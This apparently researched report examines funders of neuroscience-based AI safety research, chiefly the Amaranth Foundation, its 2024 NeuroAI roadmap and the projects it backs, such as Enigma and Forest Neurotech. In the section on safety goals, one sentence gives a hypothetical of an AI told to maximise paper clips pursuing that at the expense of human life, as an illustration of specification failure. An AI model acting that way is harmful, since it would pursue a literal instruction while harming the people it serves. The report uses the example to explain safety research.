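# Funders and organizations backing neuroscience-based AI safety research

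## What neuroscience-based AI safety research is and what it needs money for

Neuroscience-based AI safety research uses brain data, designs borrowed from the brain, or the methods of neuroscience to make AI systems safer. Its practitioners often call it NeuroAI safety research, and it is a small part of NeuroAI, the wider field in which neuroscience and AI inform each other. "Safety" here means finding out why an AI system might do harm that nobody intended, and building the means to prevent it. Private foundations, nonprofits that work like start-ups, and government programmes in the United States and Britain pay for this research or for the tools it needs. The tools account for a large part of the cost because the research depends on brain recordings and brain maps that mostly do not exist yet.

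### Why look to the brain

AI researchers have long borrowed from neuroscience, mainly to improve capabilities (what a system can do) rather than safety. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's description of repeating feature detectors in the visual cortex.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of more than 100 pages, makes the most complete case for basing AI safety on the brain. It starts from the fact that humans were the only agents then known to have general intelligence. People can handle unfamiliar situations, usually explore without getting killed, work out what a speaker means, and cooperate. The roadmap attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, which evolved to let humans learn from a society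 and take part in it. If researchers can identify these features and learn how neurons implement them, engineers might be able to build them into machines.

The roadmap also mentions that humans organize themselves into societies that reward good conduct and discourage harm, but it doesn't establish how much of human safety comes from the brain and how much from society. This matters because an AI system with a brain-like design would not automatically get the safety that comes from society.

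The roadmap also discusses a blunter objection, that humans are not safe. People wage war, favour their own family and group, and fall for manipulation. Picking an admirable person to copy, such as Gandhi, raises awkward questions about identity and values, and even a faithful copy might turn out differently, as identical twins do. Mineault and his co-authors accept all this but reply that researchers don't have to copy the whole brain. They say researchers should copy particular properties, such as the reliability of human perception or the ability to model other people's thoughts, and leave out aggression and bias.

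The reply works only as far as someone can tell the properties apart. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a plain-language version of the argument in The Transmitter, Mineault concedes that neuroscientists understand many of the relevant properties poorly, including why humans resist the trick images that fool AI. The reply also fits some of the roadmap's proposals badly. A brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does, would reproduce its vices too. Someone would then have to find them and edit them out, which the roadmap calls speculative.

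### Three goals and eight proposals

Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that sorts technical safety problems into robustness, specification and assurance. The roadmap uses this scheme, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories.

Robustness means behaving sensibly on unexpected inputs. In Mineault's example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of his dog as a chihuahua, but confidently labels it as a microwave after a little targeted noise, invisible to the human eye, is added. Specification means getting a system to "do what we mean, not what we say". An AI system told to make as many paper clips as possible would fail at this if it followed the instruction at the expense of human life. Assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended, for example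 by looking inside it. Researchers found a group of curve-detecting units in an image network partly by measuring how each unit responded to curves of different angles, much as physiologists had long done with cells in the visual cortex.

The roadmap then evaluates eight proposals. In these proposals, a digital twin is a model trained on brain recordings to predict how a particular brain or brain area responds, and a loss function is the score a network is trained to minimize. Proposals labeled "simulation" try to reproduce a human-like mind along with its safety properties, and so to reach all three goals at once.

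| Proposal | What researchers would do | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Build digital twins of sensory areas, learn what makes the brain's perception reliable, and put that into AI | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on brain activity and behaviour, then give it a simulated body in a simulated world | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from the bottom up, using its wiring and the measured activity of its neurons | Simulation |
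| Develop better cognitive architectures | Turn theories of how people think into large working programs whose parts engineers can inspect one by one | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Adjust existing AI models so that their internal representations come closer to human ones | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI on tasks in roughly evolution's order, from movement through social life to tool use | Specification |
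| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain's learning optimizes, rewards included, and give AI the parts worth having | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Apply the tools of brain research to the insides of artificial networks | Assurance |

The evidence behind these is very uneven. Sensory digital twins are the most concrete. Mineault and colleagues pooled ten published studies to estimate how much recording a model needs to capture 80% of the explainable variation in neurons' responses to natural images. They estimated about 3 hours for macaque primary visual cortex, 8 for mouse primary visual cortex, and 26 for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. A single session with current probes lasts three or four hours, so recording enough from macaque primary visual cortex is already practical, but V4 would require implants that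 keep recording for days.

The roadmap's own experiment gives only modest support to the idea that such a model would make AI harder to fool. Nobody had enough brain data to test this directly, so the team trained an artificial network to resist attack and used it in place of the brain. On a toy digit-recognition task with little training data, ordinary student networks got 45% right under attack, while students that also had to match the substitute network's internal activity got 62%. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains a network on the attacks themselves, and it got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point, though the roadmap notes that gaining a point of robustness can otherwise require doubling the computing power. In a second test, on small photographs, adding noise to the substitute network's activity reduced the benefit and eventually eliminated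 it, which is a problem because real brain recordings are noisy. The roadmap concludes that the direct route from neural data to robust AI is rather narrow, and sees more promise in understanding the brain well enough to invent new algorithms.

Fine-tuning language models on brain data has achieved even less. The roadmap cites only one attempt that bears on morality, which used brain scans of people making moral decisions. It found no effect, possibly because it had too little data. Brain data also costs more than behavioural data, which can be crowdsourced cheaply. By one estimate, a person's visible behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. In the roadmap's survey of decoding studies, the best result was about 7 bits a second from fMRI (brain scans that track blood flow) and about 13 from implanted electrodes. To justify its cost, brain data would have to capture things that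 behaviour hides, such as a motive that differs from the one a person states.

Attempts to infer loss functions face a measurement problem. Vision models' scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely AI models match neural recordings, had barely changed in six years, which suggests that present comparisons can't tell one candidate loss function from another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes to reverse-engineer the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem rather than the adult cortex, particularly the drives behind social and moral feeling, then edit them and install them in AI. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* still treats the design of reward functions as a central, unsolved problem in his programme.

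The neuroscientist Anthony Zador contributed the evolutionary curriculum, which rests on the argument that known waypoints shorten a search. Twenty yes-or-no choices make 2<sup>20</sup> possible paths, about a million. Four known waypoints divide them into five stretches of four choices each, which leaves at most 5 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 80 paths to try. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument works only if someone knows the waypoints, and Zador reports no experiment showing that evolution's order provides them.

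Emulation has the oldest argument in its favor and the highest cost. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to prefer it to other routes to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Humans would understand an emulated mind, it would inherit human values, and the slow build-up of scanning equipment would warn people that it was coming. The roadmap objects to each reason: a mind running at many times human speed might be hard to follow, human values include a desire for power, and early, cruder simulations could speed up the later ones. But it argues that emulation only needs to be safer than the alternatives. Mapping a human connectome (the neurons of a brain and the connections between them) by electron microscopy would cost an estimated $20 trillion to $59 trillion. If the costs are divided as they are for a mouse,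 nearly all of that would pay for proofreading, in which people correct the errors that software makes when it traces neurons through brain images.

Interpretability, at the other extreme, needs no new brain data and applies to AI systems that exist now. But it is unclear whether more neuroscience would help, since the roadmap acknowledges that AI researchers may already have adopted most of the useful ideas.

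### Who should do the work

Several of the more ambitious proposals run into the same shortage of data and of instruments to collect it. The roadmap therefore divides the work by the kind of organization that could carry it out. Tools and large datasets need a coordinated body, which could be a national laboratory, a research nonprofit, an ambitious start-up or a focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team and one technical goal, too large for a university lab and too unprofitable for a start-up. The roadmap names five targets for such bodies over seven years:

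- High-bandwidth neural interfaces (devices that read or change brain activity), including long-lasting electrodes and ultrasound imaging, with the aim of doubling the number of neurons that electrodes can record every two years instead of every five.
- Large recordings of animals and people behaving naturally, with human data pooled from many sites.
- Detailed virtual animals with bodies and surroundings, good enough that an observer could not tell their behaviour from the real thing, and later a setting for the evolutionary curriculum.
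- Reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with simplified neurons.
- Large general-purpose models that simulate neural activity across many species.

Ordinary academic grants suit the remaining work: using neural data to make AI more robust, improving interpretability tools, and developing benchmarks that measure how closely an AI model's representations match human ones.

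The five large targets are neuroscience tools, datasets and models that might later make safety techniques possible, but none is a safety technique itself. The items closest to today's AI systems are left to small grants, so a funder who follows the advice will spend most of the money on neuroscience. The roadmap presents the focus on neuroscience as a double benefit, since the tools would advance brain science and medicine even if AI gained nothing. The authors have a stake in the advice, since three of the fifteen list their affiliation as the Amaranth Foundation, the private funder behind the roadmap, and others work at organizations that build such tools.

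The roadmap doesn't estimate the cost of its five targets, but two of its authors, Marblestone and Payne, give a figure for a similar project in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years, including about $50 million for equipment, to map the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social habits, among them laboratory mice, monogamous prairie voles and naked mole-rats. An FRO would do the mapping. They argue that companies won't do it because an open brain map is a public good, and no single firm can capture most of the benefit. University labs can't put dozens of engineers on one five-year goal because careers there depend on tenure clocks and grant cycles. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* also calls for a dedicated institution that works to milestones.

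Their proposal has a clear theory of impact, meaning an account of the steps by which a funder's money should lead to the result it wants. The maps would show the circuits that reward mammals for bonding, parenting and play. Comparing species would show which parts of those circuits stay the same. AI laboratories would then use the common pattern as a reference design for the reward signals that train their models. The middle of this chain looks weak because most connectome data show which neurons connect but not how strongly, and the 2024 roadmap, which both men signed, says that connection strength sometimes matters more.

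### Who pays, and for what purpose

Four kinds of backer matter in this field. A foundation gives away private money and can act quickly on one donor's convictions, with little process. An FRO incubator helps scientists turn a technical goal into an organization, then finds donors or governments to pay for it. A government science programme spends public money, mostly by inviting proposals and having other scientists judge them. The largest American programme in brain research, the BRAIN Initiative, began in 2013 with several agencies taking part, including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The fourth kind is a public agency that hires programme directors for a few years at a time. Each director chooses a goal, picks the teams and can stop funding those that fall behind. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is the best-known agency of this kind.

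Each funder's stated purpose determines whether AI safety is the main aim of its money, one of several aims, or not an aim at all. Safety is the main aim of a grant given specifically to test whether brain data make an image classifier harder to fool. It is one of several aims in the request to Congress, because Marblestone and Payne also promise leads for psychiatric drugs, a template for energy-saving chips and training for graduate students.

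*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research plan from a National Science Foundation workshop held in August 2025, is an example of NeuroAI that does not aim at safety. It proposes work on three gaps in AI's abilities: weak interaction with the physical world, learning that produces brittle systems, and wasteful use of energy and data. Brittleness is a lack of robustness, so this work could make AI safer even if no one paid for safety research. Conversely, recordings that a foundation buys for safety research could just as well be used to make a more capable model. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes brain data becoming a general resource for training AI, with growing incentives to collect it outside clinics and laboratories.

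## The Amaranth Foundation

The Amaranth Foundation, the private charity behind the 2024 roadmap, is funded by one man, James Fickel, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. In 2016, at 25, he put the $400,000 he had earned from writing software and trading shares into ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, at about 80 cents a coin. *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (Vance, 2024) gives a price of more than $3,000 for November 2024. At 80 cents each, he would have bought about 500,000 coins, which would have been worth about $1.5 billion by then if he had kept them all. Fickel has kept trading, so his current wealth is uncertain, and his foundation can probably give more in some years than in others.

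Fickel had paid for research before he took an interest in biology, including a 2020 paper on Ethereum's transaction fees by the game theorist Tim Roughgarden. When the pandemic began, he tired of the cryptocurrency business, moved from San Francisco to Austin, Texas, and started reading about ageing, including work by some researchers who thought large advances in extending life were close. He wrote to start-up founders to ask where his money should go. *James Fickel*, a profile on the longevity news site Live Forever Club, dates the foundation to July 2021 and his venture capital firm, Starbloom Capital, to that September. Fickel had no scientific training. He hired Alex Colville, then a doctoral student in genetics at Stanford, and the two interviewed dozens of researchers and founders.

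### From ageing to the brain

The foundation's early grants went to the science of ageing, often quickly and with few conditions. Its project list, reproduced in Granted AI's *Amaranth Foundation*, includes Impetus Grants, which pays scientists up to $500,000 within three weeks, and the Amaranth Prize, which rewards good papers after publication, with no conditions. The foundation also funded a fellowship for young researchers and a course for scientists new to the field.

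Vance reports that the foundation first funded work on Alzheimer's disease and mental health, then moved further into brain science. One of its staff led a paper on neglected approaches to brain ageing, such as replacing lost cells or repairing the material between them. The foundation also helped fund laboratory tools, including a method from Edward Boyden's lab at MIT for imaging up to five kinds of molecule in a cell at once. Fickel invested in Bexorg, a company that keeps the cells of pig brains and donated human brains active outside the body so that drug companies can test compounds on them.

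Fickel told Vance in 2024 that he was spending to give people more healthy years and to prepare for living alongside AI. By then the foundation had backed three larger neuroscience projects, all with medical uses. E11 Bio develops ways to map brain wiring, Forest Neurotech makes ultrasound brain implants, and Enigma, at Stanford, is building a detailed model of how the brain works. He said Enigma appealed to him partly because a digital version of the brain could help train AI systems.

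The foundation's staff changed in the same direction. Colville left to run age1, a longevity venture fund whose largest backer is Fickel. Joanne Peng, who had studied computer science at Princeton and worked in Boyden's lab, became chief of staff and later research director. She led the investments in Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest. Patrick Mineault, the roadmap's first author, joined as NeuroAI lead after working at Google, Meta and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. The Transmitter's *Patrick Mineault* describes his work as making AI systems safer through insights from neuroscience. He is the only one of the foundation's five core team members whose published biography mentions safe AI.

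### How much money, and how much of it for safety

The published totals differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Vance's figures combine gifts and investments. Amaranth Foundation's *Funding ambitious research in longevity and neuroscience*, a version of its website, counts only research funding, including money promised but perhaps not yet paid. The foundation also gives two larger figures, which are probably more recent, one for grants and one for early-stage investments.

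| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The first 18 months, in about 30 companies and research groups | Vance |
| Over $200 million | Start-ups and university labs, up to November 2024 | Vance |
| Over $50 million | Research money given or promised | Amaranth Foundation |
| Nearly $100 million | Grants in all fields | The foundation's larger figures |
| Over $250 million | Early-stage investments in all fields, through the foundation and Starbloom | The foundation's larger figures |

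Some press accounts did not clearly distinguish money spent from money promised. Live Forever Club's *Crypto millionaire funds cutting-edge brain research and longevity science* (2024), a summary of the Bloomberg profile, describes Fickel as "committing" $200 million, whereas Vance writes that Fickel had already invested more than that.

The split between grants and investments has hardly changed. Of the first $100 million, start-ups received 70% and academic projects the remaining $30 million or so. Of the foundation's larger total of about $350 million, nearly $100 million, or a little under 30%, went to grants. Fickel has therefore spent most of this money on shares in young companies, many of them in biotechnology, and only the grants could have paid for open research of the kind the roadmap recommends.

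Tax records are little help in working out how much of that smaller part went to AI safety. American private foundations file public returns that list their grants, but the filings in Grantable's *Amaranth Foundation* belong to an unrelated trust with the same name. Recipients' records are also incomplete. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, lists the Rosenkranz Foundation ($2.5 million) and the Michael Antonov Charitable Foundation ($250,000) as donors to the Norn Group, which supports Impetus Grants. It does not list Amaranth, although Amaranth says it backs Impetus. The money may have passed through an intermediary, come from Fickel personally, or arrived in another year.

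The only neuroscience grant with a published amount is the $30 million for Enigma, which Vance reports. Forest raised $18 million from a group that included Fickel, Eric Schmidt, Griffin Catalyst and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation, so Fickel contributed less than $18 million. E11 Bio's grant has no published amount.

The foundation's funding for work with any stated safety aim probably totals roughly $30 million to $70 million, and is probably nearer the lower figure. Enigma's $30 million, close to a third of everything the foundation says it has given in grants, has safety as one of several aims. AI safety is the main aim of the roadmap, of Mineault's job and of a 2025 call for ideas, but these took a few people's time and probably cost a few million dollars at most. The upper figure assumes that most of the academic money from the first 18 months went to ageing, as the early projects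 suggest. That would leave no more than about $70 million for everything since, including brain ageing, Forest and further longevity work. The estimate can't be narrowed without knowing what E11 Bio received, how much of the Enigma pledge the foundation has paid, and over how many years.

### How the money should make AI safer

The foundation's theory of impact starts from the premise that the human brain is the only general intelligence known to be even relatively safe. Fickel told Vance that people know little about other kinds of mind, so engineers who raise some of a system's abilities but not others can't tell which combinations are dangerous. He therefore wants AI to have values and internal representations similar to people's, and to stay close to human abilities until someone works out how to design more powerful minds safely.

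The foundation's plan begins with grants for instruments and recordings, which researchers would use to build a digital model of the brain. They could examine any unit of the model at any moment, which they can't do in a living brain. They would then look for the mechanisms of prosocial behaviour, which make people help one another and cooperate. AI developers would build those mechanisms into their systems, or train the systems until their internal activity resembles the brain's. The foundation also expects brain-like networks to be easier to interpret, which would let engineers check whether the mechanisms were present.

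The early steps are the best supported, since researchers can already predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to pictures. The search for prosocial mechanisms is much less certain, because a model of how an animal sees may contain nothing about how it treats others. Researchers would need recordings from other parts of the brain while the animals interacted. Even then, the social behavior of mice or monkeys is an imperfect guide to human values.

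The claim about interpretability is doubtful too. Brains did not evolve to be easy to inspect, and the roadmap's clearest route to interpretable AI, a program built from separate parts, draws more on theories of thinking than on brain recordings. AI companies and governments would have to agree to keep models near human ability, and none of the projects on the foundation's list would provide a way to enforce that limit.

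Mineault has also made the case for NeuroAI to Fickel's old industry. About two weeks before he and his colleagues posted the roadmap, he gave an eight-minute talk in Bangkok at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. He tied NeuroAI to "d/acc" (defensive accelerationism), the idea that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, and argued that better knowledge of the brain could help produce them. That may be true of a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, but it seems less plausible for brain recordings in general, which can be used just as well to make AI more capable.

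### Why it both gives and invests

The foundation invites applications for ambitious projects in any form, including those from academics, focused research organizations, start-ups and people working alone. Whether donations or investment suit a project depends largely on its form. Bexorg can sell shares because it has obvious customers in drug companies, which will pay for an early test on human brain tissue, while a brain map that anyone may download needs donations because it has no such customers.

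Investment also gives access to much more money than one donor can supply. StartupIntros' *Starbloom Capital* lists the firm among the investors in a $105 million round in March 2026 for Cognito Therapeutics, which works on Alzheimer's disease. That round was larger than all of the foundation's grants to date combined. Where a technology can make money, a modest early stake may help a company reach the point where others pay for the rest.

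Fickel is also comfortable with risk, which suits him to funding NeuroAI safety research, where most proposals are speculative. He led the first funding round of Magic Lifescience, which is building a toaster-sized machine to diagnose several diseases from small samples of blood, urine or saliva. Other investors were wary because the product resembled that of Theranos, the discredited blood-testing company.

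But investors need something to sell, and there is no market yet for safer AI designs based on the brain. Starbloom lists neuroAI as one of its fields, alongside longevity biotechnology, but its recent deals have been in other areas. Besides Cognito, they include a $14 million round for Adaptyx Biosciences in October 2025 and $3.5 million for 0xbow, a cryptocurrency company, in November. The $250 million in investments is therefore poor evidence of support for AI safety, even though the two organizations share a founder and a chief operating officer.

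### Setting the agenda

The foundation tends to survey a field and publish a list of things to do in it. It first did this for ageing, in a report by its advisers and staff on what was holding the field back and which projects might help. The 2024 roadmap applied the same method to NeuroAI safety. Many of the ideas it covered had existed only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations, and Mineault and colleagues describe them as embryonic. They catalogued the proposals, set technical criteria for each, looked for gaps and made recommendations.

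The roadmap also recommends work at every level of biological detail, with large datasets as the common base, because nobody can tell in advance which properties of the brain matter. Detailed biological simulation is probably many years away and wastes computing power, but working only on abstract algorithms might miss whatever biological detail makes the brain reliable. The recommendation is reasonable under so much uncertainty, but it gives a funder few reasons to reject any project.

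At least seven of the fifteen authors had a financial tie to the foundation, including three who worked for it. Andreas Tolias and Sophia Sanborn help lead Enigma, and Andrew Payne runs E11 Bio. Adam Marblestone advises Amaranth and runs Convergent Research, the nonprofit that launched E11 Bio and Forest. Peng, a lead author, had chosen the grants.

The roadmap's recommendations closely match the grants. Of its five targets for large organizations, one includes ultrasound imaging, which Forest develops, another calls for reconstructing brain circuits, as E11 Bio does, and a third calls for large models of neural activity, as Enigma builds. The grants came first, since Vance's profile describing all three appeared on 11 November 2024 and the roadmap on 27 November. The same people probably shaped both the grants and the roadmap out of the same convictions. The foundation didn't pick these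 projects from a finished, impartial survey.

Because of this overlap, the roadmap and Amaranth's grants don't count as independent support for each other. The overlap doesn't show that the authors distorted their findings, since the roadmap includes much that hurts its sponsors' case, such as the conclusion that the direct route from brain data to robust AI is narrow. The field is also small, and most people able to judge a plan for mapping brains work on mapping brains. The roadmap also compares neuroscience proposals mainly with one another. A donor who wants to know whether Enigma is a better use of $30 million than ordinary research on the insides of today's AI systems would need advice from people with no stake in the answer.

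The foundation's advisers have similar ties. Five of the six come from longevity research, the exception being Marblestone. Four lead or helped found something that Fickel's money supports: Marblestone, Colville, Laura Deming of age1, and Martin Borch Jensen, president of the Norn Group. This arrangement gives the foundation's team of five quick access to expert advice, but much of that advice comes from people who already receive the donor's money.

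In 2025 the foundation published a request for information, a public call for ideas that a funder makes before deciding what to pay for. The foundation asked what neuroscience could contribute if AGI came within about three years. The roadmap fits poorly with that timeline because its large projects would take up to seven years. For example, one of its targets is for the number of neurons that electrodes can record to double every two years instead of every five. At the faster pace, the number would grow about 11-fold in seven years but only 2.8-fold in three, roughly what the old pace would have achieved in seven.

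On the shorter schedule, the most useful work is probably what the roadmap left to small academic grants. A funder who took the three-year question seriously would move money from new instruments to that work. The foundation's project list shows no sign of this. Its two items newer than the roadmap are a technical milestone at E11 Bio and Silver Linings, an interactive tool that estimates the economic return on ageing research.

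The foundation rarely publishes on its blog, and Reletter's *Amaranth Foundation Blog* lists only four issues. In a post from 4 June 2026, *Building AI Neuroscience*, Mineault (2026) proposes speeding up research by letting AI systems do much of it. These "AI scientists" are language models with added software for memory and tools that can read papers, form hypotheses, write analysis code and design experiments. One of his examples, an automated research agent built by Aygün and colleagues, matched the best existing methods for predicting neural activity.

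Experiments on living brains are slow and expensive, so Mineault wants to move as much of the work as possible onto computers. The first step is to build atlases, by which he means datasets complete enough for researchers to answer questions that the makers never thought of. One of his examples is FlyWire, a full wiring map of a fruit fly's brain. Teams would also build digital twins, on which an AI scientist could run thousands of virtual experiments. The teams would then test the best hypotheses on real subjects. He expects the hardest part to be giving the AI specialized neuroscience skills, which he thinks will take more data and software engineering than a single laboratory can manage.

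The plan could shorten the roadmap's schedule, and it gives the foundation a new reason to pay for the same kinds of data. But it is less clearly about safety. The first benefits Mineault mentions are treatments for brain disease and an understanding of intelligence, which would be worth having even if they didn't make AI safer. Another difficulty is that the AI scientists would improve as general AI models improve, so the neuroscience would speed up while the systems it is meant to make safe were also advancing. Analysis would speed up the most, while recordings and tests on living animals would still be limited by how long the experiments take.

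## The Enigma Project and Forest Neurotech: funded projects that led to companies

Two of the three large neuroscience projects that Amaranth backed have led to companies. People who worked on Enigma, the brain-modelling project at Stanford, helped found Metamorphic, which trains AI on brain data. Founders of Forest Neurotech, the nonprofit that makes ultrasound brain implants, helped start Merge Labs, which raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Neither company includes AI safety in its stated mission.

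### What Enigma's money bought

Enigma is building a foundation model of the brain, a large model trained on varied data that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Andreas Tolias, a professor of ophthalmology at Stanford, is one of its founding directors. Enigma has many funders besides Amaranth, which gave $30 million. The project's main paper so far, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), thanks "The James Fickel Enigma Project Fund" first, then a long list of public bodies, including the US National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, IARPA (the research agency of the US intelligence services), the German Research Foundation and the European Research Council.

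Public money probably paid for a large part of the recordings too. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview with the team, traces the training data to MICrONS, a project that recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex and then mapped their wiring. According to the Simons Foundation page *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*, Tolias led consortia funded by DARPA and IARPA that produced the largest dataset pairing brain activity with wiring. The team tests its models on data from seven mice, taken from public datasets made for modelling competitions in 2022 and 2023. Amaranth's grant supported the modelling, but it's unclear how many of the neuron recordings it paid for.

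For each recording, a mouse runs on a wheel with its head held still and watches a screen showing film clips, sports videos, photographs or artificial patterns. A microscope measures calcium signals 6 to 14 times a second; these signals rise when neurons fire. Other instruments track the mouse's running speed and the position and size of its pupil. The full dataset covers more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice, in 323 sessions. University of Göttingen's *Artificial intelligence models provide insights to understand the processing of visual stimuli* (2025) announced an earlier model from the MICrONS team that used data from 135,000 neurons, about one-seventeenth as many.

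OmniMouse is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The team cuts the recordings into two-second stretches, hides the activity of up to 3,072 neurons in the last second, and trains the model to predict it. The inputs vary across 119 combinations. Some include only the previous second of activity, while others include the activity of other neurons, the video or the animal's movements. In some combinations, the model also predicts the movements from neural activity. One model can therefore do tasks that previously required several specialized models.

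Willeke and colleagues score the model by the correlation between its prediction and what actually happened on a single viewing, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A perfect score is impossible because a neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same clip. The table compares OmniMouse with the best rival model on each task. "Small" and "large" are the versions with 5 million and 80 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training.

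| Task | Best rival, 8 sessions | Small OmniMouse, 8 sessions | Small OmniMouse, 323 sessions | Large OmniMouse, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next second from past activity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the video | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Predict neurons from 256 others | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The same, with the video | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
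| Work out behaviour from neurons (average) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

With the same eight sessions of data, OmniMouse outperforms competing models on everything except decoding running speed, so its design explains much of its advantage. It also scored 0.33 on the main track of the 2023 competition, compared with the winner's 0.29.

Extra data helped less. A fortyfold increase, from 8 sessions to 323, raised the small model's scores by between 0.03 and 0.10, and Willeke and colleagues describe the gains from larger datasets as modest. They hope that still more data will produce sudden new abilities, as small improvements seemed to do in language models, but they offer this only as an analogy. It gives funders a weak reason to expect a breakthrough from data on a few million more neurons.

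Making the model bigger helped even less. Scores barely changed between 80 million and 300 million parameters, and average behaviour decoding slipped from 0.77 to 0.76. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes the models as having about a billion parameters, which makes them sound closer to language models than they are. The largest OmniMouse does have 1.1 billion, but 779 million of those are labels identifying individual neurons, sessions and animals. The number of label parameters is the same in every version, and the part that does the general computation is much smaller.

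In the Marlowe interview, the team mentions multi-billion-parameter models trained on 128 processors and recordings from more than 300 mice. The paper includes recordings from only 73 mice, so the larger number may be a count of sessions. The paper's results suggest that a multi-billion-parameter model would gain little without much more training data.

### How far this gets towards safer AI

Enigma has made good progress on the first two steps of Amaranth's plan, the recordings and the digital model, for one part of the mouse brain. The third step, finding the mechanisms behind cooperation, seems no closer. The mice were alone, watching a screen, and the only behaviour recorded was running and eye movements. Willeke and colleagues warn that their approach may not carry over to more complex behaviour.

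They also concede that large transformers are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them. This is awkward for Amaranth, which is counting on digital twins being easy to inspect. Researchers can inspect every unit of a language model too, but language models are still difficult to understand.

The more modest goal in the roadmap was to use good models of vision to make image classifiers harder to fool. The OmniMouse tests measure how well the model predicts neurons and movements, so they don't show whether anything learned from the model would protect another AI system. Tolias and his colleagues may test that later. The experiment would be much cheaper than recording millions more neurons and more directly relevant to the safety case.

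Enigma's contribution to the capabilities of ordinary AI is so far easier to identify than its contribution to safety. To train OmniMouse quickly, the team wrote software that splits the work among many processors. The same method set a record in the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The record was one of a long series, so its effect on AI progress is presumably tiny.

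The team describes its purpose mainly in terms of science and engineering. In the Marlowe interview, members describe the model as a tool for neuroscience and a source of brain-inspired designs for more efficient computer vision. Stanford's other account of the project adds treatments for brain disorders, brain-computer interfaces, and AI that learns more like a brain. Tolias endorsed the safety argument as a co-author of the roadmap, but the team's own reasons for pursuing Enigma don't depend on AI safety.

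### Metamorphic

Metamorphic's founding team includes people who previously worked on Enigma, MICrONS and Neuropixels, a widely used electrode probe. In a job advertisement, Metamorphic says it is building foundation models trained on "rich, continuous neural data" at an unprecedented scale. The company's name refers to the founders' belief that the next advance in AI will come from a change in form rather than from larger versions of current models. The advertisement doesn't name the founders or investors, or give the amount raised.

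Metamorphic wants to learn from the principles that make the brain "efficient, flexible, and robust". Robustness is one of the roadmap's three safety goals, so the company might make AI safer in that respect if it succeeds. Efficiency and flexibility are capabilities, and a network that learned as flexibly as a brain and used less energy would be a more powerful product. Its makers would still have to find out whether it did what people wanted.

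Tolias's biography at the Simons Foundation describes a slightly different goal, AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable". Interpretability would be a safety advantage, but Metamorphic's list doesn't include it. The wording of a job advertisement is weak evidence, since its purpose is to attract engineers, but a company with safety as a main aim would have had good reason to mention safety.

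### Forest Neurotech

Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest Neurotech in 2023 as a focused research organization to develop tools for imaging the whole brain with ultrasound.

The method tracks blood flow, which increases around neurons when they fire. Ultrasound waves scatter off red blood cells, and a computer turns the echoes into a map of the flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by a laboratory developing a rival device, states that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points, each less than a millimetre across. But blood flow is an indirect signal of neural activity, and each point covers a great many neurons, so studying how a particular circuit computes would still require electrodes or a microscope.

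The skull is the other difficulty. Aleph notes that the best results of recent years came from people or animals with part of the skull removed. Forest addresses this with an implant. It licensed technology from Butterfly Network, a maker of chip-based ultrasound scanners, so it didn't have to pay to design its own chips.

Forest's known budget is small for an organization of its type. It raised $18 million from Fickel, Eric Schmidt and others, while *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), from the newsletter Neurotech Futures, puts the usual starting budget at $50 million to $100 million. Forest later received more from Convergent Research, and in 2025 it won a grant from ARIA, a British government agency, for clinical testing in the UK. Neurotech Futures reports that Forest reached human testing in less than three years and calls this pace unprecedented for medical devices,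 but gives no results from the tests. The newsletter is also not a neutral source, since it produced the article with PL Neuro, which may hold stakes in the companies discussed.

Forest's connection to AI safety is indirect. Better imaging could supply some of the human brain data that the roadmap describes as scarce, such as recordings of people making moral decisions. Forest's immediate work is medical and far removed from this use.

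### Merge Labs

Merge announced its launch on 15 January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) lists OpenAI, Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the backers of its $252 million first round. Neurotech Futures puts the company's valuation at $850 million. The round was 14 times the $18 million that Forest had raised from its donors.

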